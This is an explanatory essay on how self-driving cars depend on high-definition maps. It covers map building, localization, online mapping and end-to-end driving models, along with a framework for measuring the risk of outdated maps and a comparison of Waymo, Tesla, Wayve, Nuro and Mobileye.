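# Self-driving cars, detailed maps, and AI systems that depend on prepared surroundings

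## What does it mean for an AI system to depend on its surroundings?

A self-driving car steers, brakes and chooses its path without a human driver. Many of these cars use a detailed map of every street they serve, which the company makes before the service opens.

Suppose one of these cars has driven the same street every day for a year, in rain and at night, without a mistake. Then one night a road crew grinds off the old paint, shifts both lanes a couple of metres towards the kerb and moves the pedestrian crossing. In the morning the car's cameras and software are as good as before, but its map still shows the old street. If the software gives the map priority, the car may drive at full speed in a lane that no longer exists.

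This street is invented, but real streets often change in similar ways. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) searched thousands of hours of driving by a self-driving fleet for places where lanes or crossings had changed. They divided the maps of six North American cities into squares 30 metres on a side. Over five months, about 7 squares in every 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, the highest figure, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. They estimated the chance of meeting a changed square at any given moment at about 1 in 18,000, which is small for one car but means that a fleet will meet changed squares often. Temporary road works add further changes. In 2026 Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, recalled thousands of them after some entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction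 zones*).

### The parts of a driving system, and its maps

Engineers usually divide the driving task into four parts. Localization works out the vehicle's exact position, often by matching sensor data to a stored map. Perception identifies what is around the car, such as other vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and cones. Prediction estimates what the other road users will do next. Planning then sets a path and a speed. Waymo describes its system in similar terms. Some newer systems replace most of this chain with an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path.

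A high-definition (HD) map is made in advance and records the positions of lanes, kerbs, signals and signs to within centimetres. Waymo (2020) explains that its staff first drive sensor-equipped vehicles down each street by hand. The company then processes the laser measurements into a map with speed limits, lane lines and traffic lights, and tests it before sending it to the fleet. *SceneEdited* (2025) lists the layers of an HD map: a base of dense three-dimensional points, a layer of road features such as crossings and lane shapes, and a layer for things that change quickly, such as construction zones.

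A navigation map, the kind a phone uses for route guidance, shows which streets connect but has no lane-level geometry. The difference matters because all four parts of a driving system can draw on an HD map, and a defect in it can spread from one part to the next. He, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification*, give the example of a sharp curve that the forward cameras cannot see because it is just past the top of a hill. A correct map lets the car slow down early, while an inaccurate one can lead to an unsafe plan.

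Engineers use the word "prior" for what a system assumes about a place before it receives sensor data. An HD map supplies a very detailed prior. Lambert and Hays warn that when a map serves as a "hard prior", which the sensors cannot overrule, the system can make a confident but wrong assumption about the road. The alternative is online mapping, in which the system predicts the local road layout from current sensor data as it drives. This avoids stale information, but the system cannot map anything hidden from its sensors, such as the curve behind the hill.

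### Maps and sensors are separate choices

Relying on maps is different from relying on lidar, though public debate often treats "no maps" and "no lidar" as a single position. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses as they bounce off objects, and radar measures distance and speed using radio waves. Both, like cameras, measure the street as it is now, while a map records the street as it was on the day of the survey. A map can therefore go out of date in a way that lidar measurements do not, although lidar has failings of its own.

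Driving without HD maps has been confused with driving without expensive sensors since at least 2019. In a press release reproduced in Lidar News' *Wayve’s AI Revolution* (2019), Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving models, presented a car that drove with "only cameras and a sat-nav". The release treated the absence of HD maps and of expensive sensors as one achievement. Wayve has since distinguished the two. Its *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* still advertises driving without HD maps, but describes the software as working with any set of sensors. According to EVMagz, the company is open to adding lidar, whereas Tesla relies on cameras alone.

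Waymo uses an HD map for information about the road ahead. It combines cameras with lidar and radar to provide redundancy when something limits a camera's view (Waymo, 2026). So if a camera-only car without an HD map hits something, the missing map and the missing lidar could each have contributed, and one would have to change them one at a time to find out which mattered.

### The conditions a system is built for

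The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition in the industry standard SAE J3016, whose possible restrictions include geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. These limits are of little use if the car cannot detect when it has crossed them, so guidance from the University of York calls for it to do so and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver.

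Regulators now build on this idea. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The draft of one of those rules required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and the behaviour of other traffic, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

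A description like that doesn't exclude the rebuilt street. The street is inside the permitted area, the weather is fine, and the speed limit hasn't changed. Every condition on the list can be met while the map is wrong. Nothing triggers a stop unless the manufacturer adds "the map is current" to the conditions and gives the car a way to check it.

A related term is distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. Snow is a distribution shift for a car that learned to drive in Los Angeles. The rebuilt street is a more unusual example because it may be just an ordinary street with fresh paint to a car with no stored map, while a car with a map faces an unfamiliar disagreement between the paint and the map. A network's training data can easily lack examples of this disagreement. Lambert and Hays note that earlier public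 datasets such as Argoverse and nuScenes contained no real map changes.

### Using a support, needing it, and not noticing when it fails

A map is one kind of environmental support, which means anything outside an AI system's own perception and reasoning that people prepare for it and that its safe behaviour may depend on. Other examples are remote assistance, in which human staff respond from a distance to a driverless car's requests for guidance, and a controlled test setting where nobody behaves unexpectedly. Lidar is not environmental support because it is part of the car's own perception.

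People say that a system "depends" on a support when they mean quite different things.

A self-driving car *uses* its map if the map changes how the car drives. In an example from Waymo (2020), the map records that traffic on a side street has a stop sign, so the software can respond very quickly when another car on that street is coming too fast to stop. Without the map, the self-driving car might react a little later and still be safe.

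A car *needs* its map if it cannot drive the street at an acceptable risk without the map. This is no more a defect than a train's need for rails. If the car detects that the map is missing or wrong and pulls over, the passengers will be late, but probably nobody will get hurt.

A self-driving car is dangerous when it needs its map but does not detect that the map has failed, because it carries on at normal speed. This is a silent failure, in which a system becomes unsafe without detecting that anything is wrong. Waymo described in 2020 how its cars address this danger by comparing live sensor data with the map, detecting changed roads, rerouting and alerting the rest of the fleet. This is the company's account of its own product, and it gives no figure for how many changes the cars miss.

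### Measuring dependence

Three numbers make these differences measurable. Choose a set of streets and a definition of harm, for example collisions per million kilometres. Then let:

- R1 be the risk when the system has a correct support,
- R0 be the risk when it has no support,
- Rw be the risk when it has a wrong one.

The benefit of the support is R0 − R1. If Rw is greater than R0, the system relies on the support too much, since it would have done better on the changed street without any support.

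Don Burnette, the chief executive of the self-driving truck company Kodiak, argued in FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics goes lightweight on mapping for autonomous trucks* that once the road changes, an HD map is "worse than not being there", or in symbols, Rw > R0. Burnette was promoting a rival product and offered no measurement, so this is a hypothesis about other companies' cars. Kodiak's own trucks carry a sparse map containing little more than lane boundaries, lane connections and speed limits. They also follow a rule that Duvallet, in *Kodiak AI sparse maps*, describes as "perception over priors", which means that a truck relies on its sensors when they disagree with the map. This rule is meant to keep Rw down.

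Here is a small example. All the numbers are invented.

| Collisions per million km (invented) | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map (R1) | 2 | 2 |
| No map (R0) | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong map (Rw) | 50 | 6 |

A correct map reduces collisions from 10 to 2 per million kilometres for both cars. When the map is wrong, Car A follows it into the old lane, and its risk is five times what it would be with no map. Car B detects the mismatch, discards the wrong part of the map and uses the rest, so it is safer with a partly wrong map than with none.

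If the map is wrong for one kilometre in every thousand, Car A's average risk is 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 50, or about 2.05, and Car B's is about 2.00. Car A's severe fault barely raises its average. It adds one collision in roughly 23 million kilometres compared with Car B, and a fleet would need a very long record to detect that difference.

The same arithmetic contains a point in the map's favour. If p is the share of driving on which the map is wrong, the map lowers average risk as long as

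p < (R0 − R1) / (Rw − R1).

For Car A that limit is 8/48, or one sixth, and real city maps appear to be wrong far less often. So a company could know that its car relies too much on the map and still be right to keep the map, at least until it can build Car B. The people on the rebuilt street might disagree, because they bear nearly all of the extra risk.

A car that stops whenever its map fails can score a low R0 and a low Rw without completing any trips, so stoppages should be reported alongside these numbers. Rw also depends on *how* the support is wrong, since a missing crossing and a shifted lane are different faults. Researchers can create such faults on purpose. In one scenario, *Mind the map!* (2023) started from correct HD maps, deleted half of the pedestrian crossings and lane dividers, added some false crossings and slightly warped the result. In a variant, it left the map intact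 half of the time, because much of a real map stays correct over the years. Its experiments tested how well a network can estimate the road layout rather than collisions, but the same method would work for measuring Rw.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Ordinary testing before a car's release, even when thorough, mostly measures R1. In machine learning, developers commonly split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so whatever support was present in the first is also present in the second.

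In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels all gave the right answer in the training pictures, so no test on similar pictures could have shown which one the network had learned.

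They also describe a case with higher stakes, in which a model that detected pneumonia from X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. The token was part of the surroundings, and the model depended on it though no one had intended this.

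Another difficulty is that a training procedure can be underspecified, meaning it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained one image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the numbers the network starts from. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the normal test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the normal test was at best a weak guide to its score on the pixelated images, so picking the copy that did best on the normal test would not have helped much.

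This result suggests that misleading training data do not fully explain shortcuts, because the identically trained models had different defects. When the data allow more than one solution, chance can determine which one a model learns without the developer knowing.

The same ambiguity arises with a driving network that receives both camera images and an HD map. While it trains on streets where the map is right, it can find its lane equally well from the paint, the map or some mixture of the two, and two copies of the network could learn different mixtures. Even without a stored map, a network may rely on places it memorized from its training data. To learn what a given copy relies on, someone has to measure Rw and R0 directly, by changing the map while the street stays the same or by removing the map altogether, and compare the results.

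## What does a detailed map do for a self-driving car?

An HD map does several jobs at once, and a car may manage without some of them far more easily than without others.

Driverless cars have used lane-level maps since at least the Urban Challenge, a race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held on a disused air force base in 2007. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) describes Stanford University's entry, which came second. DARPA gave every team a digital map with lanes and stop signs, plus an aerial photograph for improving the map by hand. The map was inaccurate, so Stanford's car kept comparing it with the lane markings and kerbs that its lasers detected. Maps helped the cars in that race anticipate other vehicles' paths and make better use of their limited computing power, according to *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* by Urmson, an engineer at Google. Google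 began its own project, which later became Waymo, in 2009, and Google's founders challenged the engineers to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). A human driver still went out first to record lane markers and traffic signs, according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*.

### How companies make the map

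A survey vehicle carries lidar, cameras facing in all directions, radar, a high-precision satellite receiver and inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. The hard part is aligning the data after the drive. Satellite positions are slightly off, by a different amount each time, so a kerb recorded on two passes down the same street appears in two places.

In *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps*, a 2010 Stanford study, Levinson and Thrun treated aligning the recorded routes as one large optimization problem. The vehicle's consecutive positions had to agree with its motion sensors, each position had to stay near its satellite reading, and scans of the same spot from different passes had to match. To match two scans, the software shifted and rotated one until its points lay on top of the other's. It then adjusted all the routes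 together to find the best compromise.

Next, the software divided the ground into squares 15 cm wide. For each square, it stored the average strength of the infrared laser's reflection and how much that strength varied between measurements. Lane markings stand out clearly in the resulting map. Passing cars leave smears, but they also make the measurements vary more, so the software can give those squares less weight and nobody has to erase the cars by hand.

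The result is a picture of the ground that doesn't label which bright lines are lane edges. People used to add all such labels by hand. Bao, Hossain and colleagues (2022), in *High-Definition Map Generation Technologies for Autonomous Driving*, describe the newer method, in which people label some examples and a network trained on them labels the rest. Results with a high confidence score go into the map, while people check the others and feed them back into training. The weak point is presumably the mistakes the network makes with high confidence, since nobody checks them at this stage. One map that Bao and colleagues cite, from a fixed route in Palo Alto, has 15,242 labelled elements.

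Someone then has to check the map. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, includes manual verification in its process. Software can also catch some defects. In one study, He and colleagues wrote automatic checks for faulty geometry, lane connections and elevations, then tested them on maps in which they had planted such defects. The checks found all the planted defects and raised no false alarms. But they test whether a map is consistent with itself and with rules of road design, so they would not detect that an otherwise flawless map was out of date.

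### What the layers hold

Companies organize their maps differently, but Bao and colleagues find that most use about three layers. In the maps HERE Technologies sells, the road layer shows which roads meet, their slope and their direction of travel. The lane layer shows lines, widths, stopping areas and speed limits. The localization layer shows features a car can recognize to work out its position, such as buildings, signs and road markings.

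Lanelet2 is an open map format that turns lane markings into data a computer can plan with. Its basic unit is the lanelet, a piece of road with one left border and one right border, within which the traffic rules do not change. If the speed limit drops halfway down a street, one lanelet ends there and another begins. The format also stores the links between lanelets, so software can find a legal route by following them.

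Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024) knew of no official international requirement for how precise a detailed map must be, but they report in *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* that people in the industry usually expect 10 to 20 cm.

### How a car finds its position on the map

A map that shows lanes to within centimetres is of little use to a car that can only locate itself to within a metre. Levinson and Thrun found errors of that size even with an expensive satellite and inertial system. Some of their test roads were only 10 feet (about 3 metres) wide, which leaves a car 1.9 metres wide less than 60 cm to spare on either side.

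To solve this, the software matches the ground under the car to the map. It considers many possible positions around the satellite estimate, again spaced 15 cm apart, and keeps a probability for each. It then alternates between two steps.

In the prediction step, the software shifts all the probabilities by the movement that the car's motion sensors measured. Because that measurement has a small error, the software also spreads each probability slightly into the neighbouring positions, which makes the position estimate a little less certain.

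**Correct.** The software turns the latest lidar scans into a small picture of the ground, in the same format as the map. It lays this picture over the map at each possible position and scores the fit. Then it applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(position | scan, map) ∝ P(scan | position, map) × P(position)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the software rescales the results until they add up to 1. The fit is a product over all the squares in the picture, and each square contributes

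exp( −(m − z)² / 2(σm + σz)² )

Here m and z are the average brightness of the square in the map and in the scan, and σm and σz are the standard deviations of those brightness values. A mismatch counts for less where the brightness has varied more. Levinson and Thrun also raise the whole product to a power below 1, because the squares are not fully independent evidence and the resulting estimate would otherwise be overconfident.

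This example uses invented numbers to show one cycle for the car's sideways position only. It leaves out the extra weight the full method gives to positions near the satellite estimate.

| Distance to the left of the satellite estimate | Previous belief | After predicting | Fit of the scan | After correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cm | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
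| 45 cm | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 60 cm | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

In the predict step, 80% of each probability stays in place and 10% moves to each neighbour. The probability at 30 cm becomes 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.66. The scan fits much better at 45 cm. Multiplying belief by fit gives 0.066 for 30 cm and 0.128 for 45 cm, and dividing both by their sum gives 0.34 and 0.66. The average position, weighted by these probabilities, is 40 cm to the left of the satellite estimate.

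Levinson and Thrun's car used a similar average that gave more weight to the most likely positions. Picking only the most likely position could make a car swerve back and forth when two positions are almost equally likely. Their car repeated the calculation ten times a second.

To test the method, they mapped a large city block in July and drove it again in September, for about ten minutes in dense traffic. The typical sideways error (a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) fell from 66 cm to 9 cm, and the error along the road fell from 87 cm to 12 cm. They had no independent record of the car's true position, so they compared the results with a slower, more thorough alignment of the same drive to the same map. The 9 cm is therefore the error relative to the map, which is the kind that matters for staying in the map's lanes, provided the lanes are still where the map places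 them.

The test also shows that a map two months old can still work for localization. Levinson and Thrun designed for this by limiting how strongly a changed patch of ground can count against a position. But a good position match does not prove that the rest of the map is current. On a street where a crew has moved the lanes, a car might find its position correctly from the ground that has not changed, then use that position to follow the old lanes precisely.

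### What the rest of the software takes from the map

Once the car has its position, the other stages can look up what should be around it, such as traffic lights. Lidar and radar can't measure whether a light is red or green, so the car has to use a camera. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, used a map to predict where each light would appear in the camera image, which made the light's state easier to detect. Their map also recorded what each light controls. Without that information, a car at a junction with separate signals for turning could identify each light's colour correctly and still follow the wrong light. If a mapped light doesn't appear in the image, the software can allow for the possibility that a parked lorry is blocking it or that the power is out. Without the map, it might treat the junction as having no lights.

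A detailed map helps the software predict where other road users are likely to go. A car in a turning lane, for example, will probably follow one of that lane's connections. Waymo notes that many shops have roller shutters and lowered kerbs that look like driveways. A map that marks the real driveways lets the software expect cars from those and not from the shopfronts. However, people don't always behave as expected. In one Waymo video, a car comes the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. The map records that the street is one-way, but the self-driving car has to detect the oncoming car with its sensors.

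The map helps the car plan by supplying lane connections, speed limits and local rules. San Francisco has "Safety Zones" where passengers board buses and streetcars, and unless a sign indicates otherwise, a car may not pass a bus stopped there at more than 10 mph. Waymo stores these zones in its map. HERE Technologies' *Debate worth having* (2025) similarly argues that a sign at the edge of a village can lower the speed limit without showing a number, and that sensors may detect the sign without the software understanding it. HERE sells maps, but its argument is reasonable. A developer could also teach the rule to the software directly, much as human drivers learn it for their test.

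The map's information about distant or hidden stretches of road is harder to replace. Wijaya and colleagues say the map has the advantage more than 200 metres ahead or around a corner. At 110 km/h, a car covers 200 metres in about six and a half seconds. A better camera would not reveal a bend behind a hill. A car without a map could slow down before every blind crest, as a careful driver does on an unfamiliar road, but the trip would take longer. A car with a map still needs to be cautious, because the map can show the bend but not a lorry that has just broken down there.

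Map companies go further and claim that automated cars will always need maps. In Bansal (2026), *There's no such thing as mapless automated driving*, an article by a staff writer at the Dutch map company TomTom, an executive argues that an end-to-end model can predict a "fantasyland" ahead unless a map ties it to reality. In an article from HERE, the company's product manager says that cars without maps are "driving blind". Both companies sell maps, and neither article reports an experiment. HERE's article also quotes an outside engineer, Michael Frenkel, who thinks that a car able to drive anywhere in all conditions would not need a map, because its AI would be good enough. He doubts that anyone will build such a car, and sees the map as a way to reduce the computing load until then.

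### Waymo's position in 2026

Waymo claims less for its maps than the map companies do. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), it describes them as "another input", like the sensors but acting as a memory. Waymo says they help most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and free computing power for whatever is new, such as a sudden detour.

The phrase suggests that the map is not a hard prior, but it does not specify how much weight the map gets. Maps also fail differently from sensors. An error in a shared map affects every car in the fleet that uses that stretch of road until someone corrects it, whereas mud on a lidar affects only one car.

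Waymo says it also uses HD maps to "jump-start" validation, the gathering of evidence that its cars are safe enough, so that it can offer rides without a human driver from the first trip. In Munich, it plans to begin with manual driving and HD mapping, then continue with trained specialists behind the wheel, and it aims to open to the public towards the end of 2027. Waymo (2026) reports that in London, staff drove tens of thousands of miles manually and the company trained its software in a simulated London before the cars began driving themselves with specialists on board.

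Waymo doesn't explain how maps help with validation, but they probably help by showing what needs to be tested. A company that wants to remove the driver must show that the car will be safe on particular streets, and a map lists every junction, crossing and lane connection in the service area. Engineers can find the awkward ones, rebuild them in simulation and send test drivers there. The cars that later carry passengers use the same map, so the test results should still apply. Without a map, the company has to use results from streets it has tested to argue that the car is safe on others, and it may not know which junctions it has missed.

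This makes the map part of the safety argument as well as a driving aid. It lowers R1, the risk with a correct map, and during validation it gives the company better grounds for believing its estimate of R1 before anyone rides in the car. In principle, a car could drive well without its map even if the company had no good evidence that it would. When a crew rebuilds a junction, some of the evidence about that junction goes out of date along with the map, even if every car copes with the new layout.

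Waymo also has a separate onboard system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. This check offers less protection against a wrong map if it takes its lanes and limits from that same map.

### What a map costs, and how late it is

Detailed maps are cheap to store. Levinson and Thrun's maps took up about 10 megabytes per mile, so 5,000 miles of street would fit into 50 gigabytes. The main expense is vehicles and people. Bao and colleagues report that HERE used more than 400 mapping vehicles worldwide, and Wijaya and colleagues conclude that the cost of such fleets limits the area they can cover and how often they can return. Mapping can also be a minor nuisance to residents. During Waymo's tests in London, people complained about the noise of mapping cars shunting back and forth, according to Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the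 EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026).

Mapmakers can save money on the first survey. He and colleagues built lane-level maps of roads in four German cities from public road and elevation data, without sending out a survey vehicle. However, their software calculates the lanes from the recorded lane count and road width, so it cannot detect an unusual layout that the records leave out.

A detailed map needs continual updates, and how quickly they must happen depends on the layer. One scheme that Wijaya and colleagues describe sorts map information by how fast it changes: seconds for vehicles and pedestrians, minutes for fallen trees or illegally parked cars, hours for road works and lane closures, and days or longer for lanes and signals. Survey fleets can't keep up with the faster-changing layers. The usual solution is crowdsourcing, in which ordinary cars or robotaxis report changes as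 they drive. But their sensors are less accurate than a survey vehicle's, and their reports may conflict.

Even crowdsourced updates cost money. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recruiting Heterogeneous Crowdsource Vehicles for Updating a High-definition Map*, modelled a map company that pays passing vehicles for fresh data about one place and whose loss from old information grows with the square of its age. They proved that under the cheapest policy, the company buys nothing until its information reaches a certain age, then pays for only one type of vehicle, and later pays for any vehicle that comes by. With their illustrative prices, a car with poor sensors costs 2 units and returns usable data 60% of the time, or 3.3 units per usable update, while a better-equipped car costs 2.5 units and succeeds 70% of the time, or 3.6 units per usable update. Some delay is therefore a sensible business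 decision as well as a technical limit. But the model counts only the company's own losses. If it included the risk to people on the street, the company would have to buy updates sooner.

After a road changes, the map stays out of date until a car passes the spot, detects the change and uploads it, and the company processes the report and sends out the correction. Waymo has automated most of this, though in some cases its mapping staff check a change before it reaches the rest of the fleet. The check adds to the delay, but it can keep one car's mistake from spreading to all the others.

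At the Pittsburgh rate of about 7 changed map squares in every 1,000 over five months, roughly 1 square in 700 would be wrong on any given day if the changes were spread evenly and each stayed uncorrected for a month. If the company corrected each change within a day, the figure would fall to about 1 in 21,000. Temporary road works would raise both figures. The share of squares that are wrong is roughly the p in the earlier formula, so faster updates reduce the average harm from a wrong map without changing how the car drives. They don't help the first car to reach the rebuilt street, because it still has the old map.

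## How does a car drive without a detailed map, and what help does it still get?

A car with no stored map has no outdated lanes to follow down the rebuilt street. It has to work out where to drive from its sensors each time, either by online mapping or with an end-to-end driving model, which may never map the lanes.

### Drawing the map on the move

Planning software needs lane positions in metres, as if seen from above. A camera supplies a perspective picture, where parallel lane lines converge and a few pixels near the horizon can cover many metres of road. Online mapping has to convert the camera's view into the view from above, and *MapFM* (Ivanov, Yuryev and Yudin, 2025) presents a network that does this in three steps.

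First, an image network processes pictures from six cameras around the car. For each patch of each picture, it produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarize what the patch shows, such as a painted edge or a kerb. Ivanov and colleagues started with DINOv2, an image network already trained on a huge collection of pictures, and trained it further on street scenes.

Next, the software lays an imaginary grid of squares, each 30 cm wide, over the ground. The grid reaches 30 metres ahead of the car and behind it, and 15 metres to each side. The software has each camera's position and angle, so it can calculate which parts of which pictures show a given square. The network combines the features from those parts into one description of the square. Engineers call the resulting grid a bird's-eye view.

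Finally, a decoder turns the grid into lines. Each of its 100 slots can output one line of 20 points, labeled as a lane divider, road boundary or pedestrian crossing. These lines resemble the ones in a stored map, so planning software can use them in much the same way.

Developers train the network by comparing its output with correct lines. Ivanov and colleagues took these lines from the maps in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The network therefore learned from detailed maps, although a car using it doesn't need one of the street it is driving on.

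The test counted a predicted line as correct if it lay close enough to the real one, with limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The best version scored 69 out of 100 on mean average precision, up from 66 for the network it improved on. The score is higher when a network finds more of the real lines and predicts fewer false ones. Even the strictest limit is much looser than the 10 to 20 cm accuracy that the industry expects of a stored map. The 30-metre range is also short, since a car at 50 km/h covers it in just over two seconds.

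Nuro, an American company that develops self-driving software, has tried to combine a stored map with online mapping. Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales*, describe a network that receives a possibly outdated map along with the sensor data and learns when to keep the map's lines and when to correct them. Real changes are too rare to train on, so they trained it on artificial ones and tested it on real ones from Nuro's backlog of old maps. It handled small changes well, such as a slightly altered kerb. At a rebuilt junction or a new central reservation, it struggled to reject the old map or produced a confused layout. The researchers suspect that the map was right so often during training that the network learned to favour it over even a clear view of the road. A car with this network could still go wrong on the rebuilt street, even though its sensors detect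 the new paint.

### From sensor data straight to a path

An end-to-end driving model does not have to draw a map before it plans a path. *Training Cars to Reason* describes one such model, Alpamayo-R1, from the chip company Nvidia. The model takes in two seconds of video from each of four cameras, the car's recent positions and headings, and text commands. It outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds, along with written reasoning.

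Developers often train these models by imitation. They record a drive, have the network propose a path at each moment, and measure the gap between that path and the one the driver took. The training procedure then calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal weights would affect the gap. It uses these calculated effects, called gradients, to adjust all the weights slightly and shrink the gap. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, wrote in a post quoted by Teslarati that the gradients in Tesla's network "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs".

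In end-to-end training, a perception error counts only to the extent that it changes the car's path. When engineers train perception separately, a lane line that is half a metre off counts as the same error whether or not it would affect the driving.

Elluswamy gives two more reasons in a passage that the blog qwagrox reproduces. One is that human values are very hard to write down as rules and easier to learn from data. The other is that nobody can cleanly define the boundary between perception, prediction and planning. If a delivery van has stopped in the lane, for example, a perception module might correctly report its position, size and speed. A human driver would also notice the open rear doors and the courier walking away with a parcel, and conclude that the van won't be moving soon. Any fixed list of what perception passes to planning will leave out details like these.

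### Where the companies stand

A company's choices about maps and end-to-end learning are separate. An end-to-end model could take an HD map as one of its inputs, and a car with separate modules could use online mapping.

Tesla rejects HD maps and separate modules in favor of cameras and a single large network. Wayve also trains end to end without HD maps, and argues mainly that this makes it easier to expand. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes the goal as an intelligent robot that can scale "without needing onerous infrastructure". If the software can drive anywhere, nobody has to survey a new city first, and carmakers can sell the system to customers wherever they live.

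Nuro's position is more mixed. Bateman and colleagues report that, away from construction sites, many mapped features stay correct for months or years. They object to the cost of HD maps, which a business built on them might never earn back on quiet roads. But they also think online mapping alone isn't enough, because sensors have a limited range and field of view.

Nuro also combines end-to-end learning with parts that engineers can test separately. In an interview with Dickmann (2026), Tilo Schwarz of Nuro says that end-to-end learning suits some tasks, such as interpreting a police officer's wave, because programmers can't write a rule for every gesture. The system still outputs the objects it has detected and their movements, so engineers can measure, for example, how well its perception detects a certain object in the rain at a certain distance.

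Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, stores a map but builds it without a survey fleet. Customers' cars detect lane lines and signs with their cameras and send compact descriptions, which Mobileye's software merges automatically. This should keep the map up to date on busy roads, and less so on roads that few customers use. Mobileye's software is also a compromise, according to a post on an investors' forum, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025). The company has kept its separate modules and rebuilt some of them with end-to-end learning.

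### Waymo's objection to pure end-to-end driving

Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and decided against them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the systems could not meet the company's safety standard "at the scale that we operate". Thirumalai argues that even the best large models still hallucinate. Such errors are more serious in a car than in a chatbot, whose user can ask again after a bad answer.

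Waymo also objects that engineers can't easily tell how such a system reaches its decisions. The disagreement is limited, because Waymo has itself replaced many small specialized models with fewer, larger ones, though it doesn't rely on a single network without checking its output.

The check comes from the separate onboard system that vets each planned path, which Waymo calls an independent validation layer. It is itself an AI system and is also meant to block paths that risk a collision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main system proposes a dangerous path once in a million kilometres and the checker misses one dangerous path in a hundred. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in 100 million kilometres. But they may not fail independently. If glare hides a pedestrian from the sensors both systems use, the checker will approve the same bad path.

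Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, a Canadian company, as the rivals that go further, but prints no reply from them. Elluswamy had given part of an answer in a post ten months earlier, writing that separate modules lose information at every boundary and so carry risks of their own. The rivals could also reply that a validation layer can also sit on top of an end-to-end model. If so, Waymo has a good argument against running such a model unchecked and a weaker one against building it. The model would still be hard to inspect, and Schwarz largely agrees with Waymo on that point.

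Axios notes that Waymo would also benefit from the standards it wants the industry to adopt, because they would favour a company with years of testing, and that Waymo's rivals could still turn out to be right if AI improves rapidly.

### What a "mapless" car still receives

A car without an HD map still needs a route to its destination. Wayve's system uses "standard navigation maps" similar to those human drivers use, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Wayve Wants to Take On Waymo*. Tesla has also listed maps and navigation among its network's inputs, alongside camera video. Like HD maps, navigation maps can go out of date. If a street has become one-way since the last update, the route may direct the car to turn into oncoming traffic, so the car has to detect the sign and avoid the turn.

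The software then has to pass the route to the driving model, perhaps as a command, such as "turn right at the next junction", or as a series of points on the road. The experiments below show that the choice of format can affect whether the car stays on the road.

A car may also benefit from data that other vehicles collected in the same area. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes driving one model through 90 cities in 90 days, without HD maps or retraining for any region. Wayve's own test fleet had never used the system in 62% of those cities, but its partners had supplied at least a little data from most of them. Only 14% of the 90 cities, or about 13, had contributed no data. If driving networks can memorize places, the data from the other cities could have helped the model drive there.

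The last kind of help is a person who can take over. All of the more than 10,000 hours that Wayve logged on that tour were supervised. The company planned robotaxi trials for 2026 and supervised software in consumer cars from 2027, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*. Nuro put safety operators in its cars when it began driving in Tokyo without having trained on any Japanese data, as Sriram (2026) reports in *Nuro’s Self-Driving Car Tech Hits Tokyo Streets in First International Deployment*. It had first tested the system on a closed course in Las Vegas, in simulation, and in "shadow mode", where the software makes decisions but doesn't control the car.

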